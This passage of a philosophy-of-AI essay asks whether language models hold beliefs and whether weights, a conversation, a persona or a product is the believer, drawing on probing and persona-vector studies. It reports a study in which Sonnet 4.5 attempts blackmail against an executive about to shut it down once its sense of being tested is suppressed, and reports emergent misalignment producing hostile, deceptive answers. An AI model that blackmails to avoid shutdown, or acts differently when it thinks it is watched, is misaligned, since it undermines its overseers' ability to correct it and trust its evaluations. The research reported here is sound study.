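They therefore want researchers to start by observing behaviour in varied conditions. A tester can change the wording and purpose of prompts, the tools a model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it is given. They cite a study in which Geng and colleagues asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics, and observed whether the models chose disposable or reusable cutlery. After the models had debated the issue or read about it, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted.

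Friedman and Duede borrow their main analogy from neuroscientists who complained in 2017 that their field studied circuits too much and behaviour too little. Weakly electric fish sense objects in the dark with an electric field. Researchers had studied the fish's brains using signals that covered the whole body. They didn't learn that prey produce much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they applied these narrower signals, they found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

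The objection is strong against anyone who would infer a belief from a probe's accuracy, but weaker against Chalmers, whose programme involves interpreting both the mechanisms and the behaviour of AI systems. Interventions also depend on behaviour, since they show that a model uses a state by changing the model's behaviour. In the Spanish passage experiment, the researchers tested the same state in several tasks and found that it mattered in some of them, which is a small example of what Friedman and Duede ask for.

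Behaviour alone can leave open whether a model believes what it says. Friedman and Duede say that Geng and colleagues' results don't depend on whether the models really have beliefs. If so, the results don't show whether the debate persuaded the models or they were playing along. Testing the models in more situations would help to decide this, and evidence from inside them might too.

Internal evidence can also show that a model does not treat a situation as the tester intended. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space early on. When the researchers removed these directions and others like them, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it called the scenario a test in its written reasoning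 fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent. A tester who did not know this might have tried many versions of the story while the model treated them all as a test. In this case she could have found out from the written reasoning, but a model may not always write such things down.

Both sides could design a better experiment without a complete theory of belief. Researchers could add a probe to the test in which a user interrupts a story that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome to book a real flight. If the probe classifies "The tower is in Rome" as true during the story and false during the booking, it is tracking what the model temporarily accepts. If it classifies the sentence as false both times, it may be tracking a belief. The researchers could then change the activations so that the probe classifies the sentence as true. If the assistant then booked a flight to Rome, and a similar change had no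 effect on a story set in Paris, the representation would be guiding action as a belief does, and not just supplying a setting for the story.

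## Which whole system the belief would belong to

The same weights can be used to write a story in which the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and to book a flight to Paris to see it. Before we can say what the system as a whole believes, we have to say what counts as the whole system.

### Four candidates

The smallest system that might hold the belief is the set of trained weights. Everyone who uses the same version of a chatbot uses the same weights, and the weights do nothing until a program uses them to process text.

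The second candidate is the model as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. A particular computer chip would be a poor candidate, because a company may process one part of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many people's conversations at once (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

A third candidate is the persona, the character the model presents. The helpful assistant is one persona, and it appears in many conversations. A single conversation can also contain several personas.

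The largest candidate is the product, which includes the model, the instructions the company adds to each conversation, and any search tools, saved memories and files the assistant can use.

### A meeting at four

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant when her meeting is. The assistant checks her calendar and tells her that it is at four. The model's training ended before the meeting was arranged, so its weights can't contain the time.

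The weights also don't change when the assistant reads the calendar. The same weights may be in use at that moment in a conversation with a stranger who has never heard of the meeting. They give the assistant the ability to read calendars, but it would be odd to say that they believe anything about this one.

Murray Shanahan doubts that a model knows even the facts its weights store. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he allows that a model "encodes" or "contains" the knowledge that Burundi is south of Rwanda, but only as an encyclopedia does. If someone said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was, we would take it as a figure of speech. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can also predict that "little" will follow "Twinkle, twinkle", although there is no fact there to know.

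But a model that predicts words may also have learned facts. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan writes that he never meant that chatbots cannot have beliefs because they are "just" predictors. His claim is about when the word "belief" is appropriate, and he finds it misleading to use the word for something completely passive, like a set of weights.

The model running in the conversation is a better candidate. When it processes the word "four" in the calendar entry, its attention layers compute and store pairs of lists of numbers. One list in each pair, the key, indicates what kind of information is there, and the other, the value, carries the information. When the model processes a later word, it looks for relevant keys and draws on their values. Beckmann and Butlin call these links "attention streams". In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model, a token with a hundred others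 before it has

8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier tokens = 64,000 streams

If the user now asks whether she can take the 3.30 train, which takes an hour to get there, the stored information about the meeting can affect the answer. An interpretationist might call that information a belief because it explains the assistant's answer. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state with this content and check that it influenced the answer.

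Some products switch models during a conversation, for instance from a fast one to one that reasons at length. Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the conversation's memory thread. Beckmann and Butlin say his view implies that the same individual continues through the switch. They themselves think a new mind takes over, because the new model can't use the old model's keys and values and has to compute its own from the whole transcript.

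This hardly matters for the calendar, because the word "four" is in the transcript. It could matter for something the first model had not yet written. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude started the line. Another model that took over after the first two words might have ended the line with "habit".

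The helpful assistant persona is a natural candidate for the whole that believes the meeting is at four. But the same persona is also talking to the user's colleague, and in that conversation it can't say when the user's meeting is. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a harder case, in which two users give the same persona conflicting reports of a recent event. They suggest that a mind with different beliefs in different branches is no stranger than a person with different beliefs at different times. The comparison is not exact, because someone who changes her mind gives up her old belief, whereas the branches exist side by side and never merge. If we have to add "in this conversation" whenever we say what the persona believes, then the whole that has the belief seems to be the conversation.

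Unlike the conversation, the product can open the calendar again tomorrow, and if the user has moved the meeting to five, it will say "five". Shanahan thinks "belief" becomes more appropriate as we add abilities to a model, first conversation, then images and tools, and finally a body. He thinks the word fits best when someone walks over to a pot, sees whether it is full and adjusts what she says. The product does a modest version of this when it checks the calendar.

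However, someone who has forgotten about a meeting doesn't know when it is just because she wrote it in her diary. She has to look it up first. The same seems true of a product that has access to a calendar but has not opened it. Saved memories are a less clear case. If the company's software adds "Her meeting is at four" to the start of every new conversation, the product has the information before anyone asks and can use it to plan a journey or suggest a time for lunch.

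### The Chinese room

The American philosopher John Searle raised an older form of this question in 1980. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the rules to match the shapes of the symbols and pass back others. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. He concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, because he does everything a computer does when it runs one.

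According to the systems reply, Searle was wrong to consider only the man in the room, who is just one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. The system also includes the rule book, the symbols and the paper the man makes notes on. On this view, the system as a whole understands Chinese.

Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system wouldn't either.

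The systems reply shows a gap in the first argument. A whole can have a property that none of its parts has, so the fact that the man doesn't understand Chinese doesn't prove that the room doesn't. But the reply gives no reason to think that the room understands Chinese. Someone who thinks it does needs a theory on which answering well, or having the right internal organisation, is enough for understanding.

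Searle's answer doesn't rule out that a part of the man understands Chinese. Once he has memorised the rules, the system is a part of him, and a part can have information that the whole person lacks, as your visual system does about your eye movements. A defender of the systems reply can say that the man's brain now supports two sets of abilities. He gives his own opinion when asked in English whether he likes hamburgers, but when asked in Chinese he might give the opposite answer without knowing it. Searle found it implausible that the second set amounted to understanding, since nothing in it connects the symbols with hamburgers. That is a reasonable challenge, but it doesn't depend on the man's own ignorance of Chinese.

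Even if the weights don't contain the time of the meeting, the conversation or the product may still know it. Searle's man who has memorised the rules resembles a language model with several personas, because in both cases one mechanism gives different answers depending on which character is speaking.

### A character who denies that the Earth is round

Suppose a user asks the assistant to play a sea captain who thinks the Earth is flat, and the assistant writes, in the captain's voice, that a ship that sails too far will go over the edge. These words seem to express someone's belief that the Earth is flat, but it isn't obvious whose belief it is.

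Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an account of such cases based partly on their experience at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting what a person will write next often requires modelling what that person believes and wants. Posttraining then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and think it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to the characters, even if it is risky to ascribe any to the author.

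On this account, the captain believes that the Earth is flat in the way that a character in a novel might. The model need not believe it, just as a novelist need not share her characters' opinions. If a character says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have meant the character to be wrong, or she may have thought it was true. She can easily write a character who knows less chemistry than she does, but she would find it hard to write one who correctly answers chemistry questions that she can't answer herself. A model's correct answers, in any character's voice, are therefore better evidence of what its weights store than its mistakes are.

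Marks and colleagues also describe a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, no character lies, although the weights still store the results. A tester who heard only the denial couldn't tell which had happened. She could ask about the Olympics and the winner of the 2022 football World Cup in the same question. Bob wouldn't know who won the World Cup, while Alice would have no reason to hide it.

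It isn't certain that personas account for everything an assistant does. At one extreme, the model is an agent that merely plays the Assistant and has aims of its own, and perhaps beliefs that no character expresses. At the other, it is like the engine of a simulation and has no aims. To learn more, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to toss a coin. Claude would solve a problem about dice if the coin landed heads, and write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. Claude completed the user's message with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Before posttraining, the model showed no such preference on average across similar prompts. The Assistant's preferences therefore affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. The model itself might have acquired those preferences, or they might have carried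 over from one character to another.

Shanahan suggests that we can talk fairly freely about a chatbot's beliefs if we understand its behaviour as role play, whether it is playing the captain or the helpful assistant. This is a good way to avoid ascribing the captain's opinions to the model, but it treats two very different performances alike. The captain's belief about the Earth affects only what he says, while the assistant's belief about the meeting comes from a real calendar and determines which train it books. If an actor playing a doctor correctly set a real broken leg, we would think she knew something about setting bones.

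### Signs of belief inside a model that plays a role

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to check whether the internal signs of truth in Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model change when the model takes on a character. For each of 15 historical personas, they wrote false claims that the person would have accepted. One of the claims for Charles Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

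When they simply told Llama to be the historical person, it took on the identity in every test, but the probe's readings of the false claims stayed close to those for other falsehoods. They also trained the model in several ways. Ordinary persona training used 300 questions with in-character answers. A deeper method trained the model on the character's values and on descriptions of itself as that character. A third method trained it on bad medical advice, and it began to behave badly on other subjects as well, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

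The table gives the results for Llama. In the first column, a shift of 1 would take a claim from the model's average for false statements to its average for true ones. For the other columns, the researchers made the model assert a claim, then either told it that many experts disagreed or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
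|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persona training | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable, because that model had no historical character and was given different claims. Its shift of 0.28 is for falsehoods about historical atrocities and the people responsible for them.

After ordinary training, the model often withdrew a claim while still speaking as the character. As Darwin, for example, it might concede that there was no aether. The probe results and the behaviour therefore both indicate that this kind of role play is shallow, although Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something like plausibility instead of belief. After deeper training, the model mostly stood by the character's mistakes and used them in its reasoning, which is harder to dismiss as acting.

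Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes. They looked for a direction in the activations of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, that separated correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. They included prompts in which a user declared an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, to avoid finding a direction that only tracked what the model was about to say.

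They then gave the model a conversation in which it seemed to have talked about the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. Afterwards, incorrect answers about these subjects lay further in the "factual" direction than correct ones. The model's accuracy on such questions fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, but it still got 95 per cent of general questions right. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science fiction stories had much less effect.

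The two studies' findings are compatible if it matters how a model comes to play its part. A description of Darwin needn't mention the aether, whereas Lampinen and colleagues asked about the subjects the conversation had covered. An hour of defending the flat Earth might change a model's representation of the Earth's shape even if an instruction to play the captain does not.

Lampinen and colleagues take the flips as a sign of role play rather than a change in what the model believes. If the conversation is the believer, this seems right, because hardly anyone changes their mind every time they stop speaking. But Beckmann and Butlin cite the same results as evidence that a model represents truth relative to a persona. On that reading, each side of the argument could have its own stable view. The two interpretations differ over whether a character can have beliefs, not over the activations.

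### Persona vectors

Beckmann and Butlin take personas more seriously as candidates for having beliefs than they would if personas seemed to be only characters in a text, because researchers have found mechanisms that produce personas. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil or flattering the user. When researchers push the activations along it, the model's behaviour changes on almost every subject.

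This helps explain emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about half of a set of unrelated questions. The training seems to have moved the model along an "evil" direction that it already had, since it can't have learned hostile opinions about politics or dinner guests from code.

Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, such as analyst and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. In a Gemma model, just four dimensions accounted for 70 per cent of the variation between roles. The dimension that accounted for the most variation had roles like the helpful assistant at one end and roles like ghosts and demons at the other.

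Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment with Qwen3 32B, using a conversation that had gradually led the model to present itself as conscious. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored keys and values for the model's own earlier messages towards the assistant persona, without changing the text of the conversation. The model now called itself a "language model" all ten times. A persona therefore seems to persist partly through stored activations and not only through the text, although the researchers call their results preliminary.

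They use these findings to propose two new candidates for the mind. The first is the part of a conversation in which a single persona is active, so a conversation that drifts from the assistant to the ghost contains two minds in succession. The second is the set of mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. On this view, someone who lost her account and got the ghost to reappear in a new conversation would have found the same individual again.

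Beckmann and Butlin distinguish personas from roles, so the sea captain is not a believer on either view. A persona is a stable set of dispositions that a model tends to return to, and it can play a role such as Darwin. The helpful assistant would be playing the captain as a role, and would still believe that the Earth is round.

Dividing a conversation between personas works better for values than for facts like the time of a meeting. After the railway worker Phineas Gage survived an iron rod through his brain, people who knew him said that he was "no longer Gage", but he kept his memories. If the assistant reads the calendar and then turns into the ghost, the ghost can still use the information that the meeting is at four. It would be strange to say that one believer had lost this belief and another had immediately gained it without looking at the calendar, so it is simpler to treat the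 conversation as the believer here.

### Whether anything lasts long enough to have a belief

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that any such subject lasts through a conversation. As Beckmann and Butlin present his argument, a model runs a new computation for each token, and only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one run to the next. He calls the apparent speaker a "persisting interlocutor illusion". We might compare a conversation to a letter written by a line of strangers, each reading it so far and adding one word, so that the letter may say "I remember" even though no single writer remembers anything.

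Beckmann and Butlin reply that the runs share much more than the transcript, because attention streams carry unwritten information, such as the plan to end a line with "rabbit". This answers the comparison with strangers, who can't see each other's unwritten plans.

But when a company moves a conversation to another server, it usually doesn't transfer the stored keys and values. The new server recomputes them from the transcript, with almost identical results. Birch could say that the transcript and the weights therefore already determined everything. That seems true, but the stored representation of "rabbit" still shapes the line, whether the server received it or recomputed it.

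Models' descriptions of themselves are weak evidence of how many subjects there are. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) includes an exchange in which he told Claude that he was having a similar conversation with it in another window. Claude wrote that it and the instance in the other window were "two parallel instantiations of the same underlying patterns and potentials". In another exchange, it described each instance as a performance that would never happen again in quite the same way. Shanahan finds merit in such images but doesn't treat them as reports of an inner life. Claude's descriptions also depended heavily on what he had just suggested.

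A belief doesn't need a subject that lasts long. Someone who forgets a phone number as soon as she has dialled it still knew it while dialling. But a belief has to be able to guide more than one thing, and a single run of the computation produces only one token. If single runs were the only subjects, no behaviour could show that one of them had integrated a fact with anything else. Interpretationists have a reason to choose a larger subject. Beckmann and Butlin say that Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for whatever we can predict well by ascribing simple, coherent beliefs and desires to it, without dividing the system too finely.

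### Which behaviour counts as evidence

Which system we treat as the whole also determines which behaviour is relevant to its beliefs. The table applies this to the belief that the meeting is at four.

| What the assistant does | Trained weights | One conversation | Persona across conversations | Product with the user's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later in the conversation, it advises against the 3.30 train | Shows only an ability to use the time | Supports the belief | Supports the belief in that conversation | Supports the belief |
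| In a colleague's conversation, it can't say when the meeting is | Counts against the belief | Irrelevant | Counts against a single shared belief | Irrelevant |
| The next day, in a new conversation, it opens the calendar and says "four" | Shows only an ability to read calendars | Irrelevant, because this is another conversation | Weak support | Shows that the product can find out |

Many tests of coherence, such as Andrews and Sarkar's, put each question to a model in a separate conversation. If the believer is the set of weights, or a persona that spans conversations, then contradictory answers are evidence that it lacks a stable belief. If each conversation is a separate believer, contradictory answers are closer to a disagreement between two very similar believers. *From Prompts to Posteriors* found that stronger models are mostly coherent within a conversation but often not across conversations.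 The same data can therefore support ascribing beliefs to each conversation and count against ascribing them to the weights.

A researcher should therefore say which whole system she means before she sees the results. Otherwise she could explain away any contradiction by assigning the conflicting beliefs to different parts of the system. The right choice may also depend on why someone is asking. If a user wants to know whether she can rely on the assistant to remember her meeting next week, a consistent conversation today is weak evidence, and she should start a new one and ask again.
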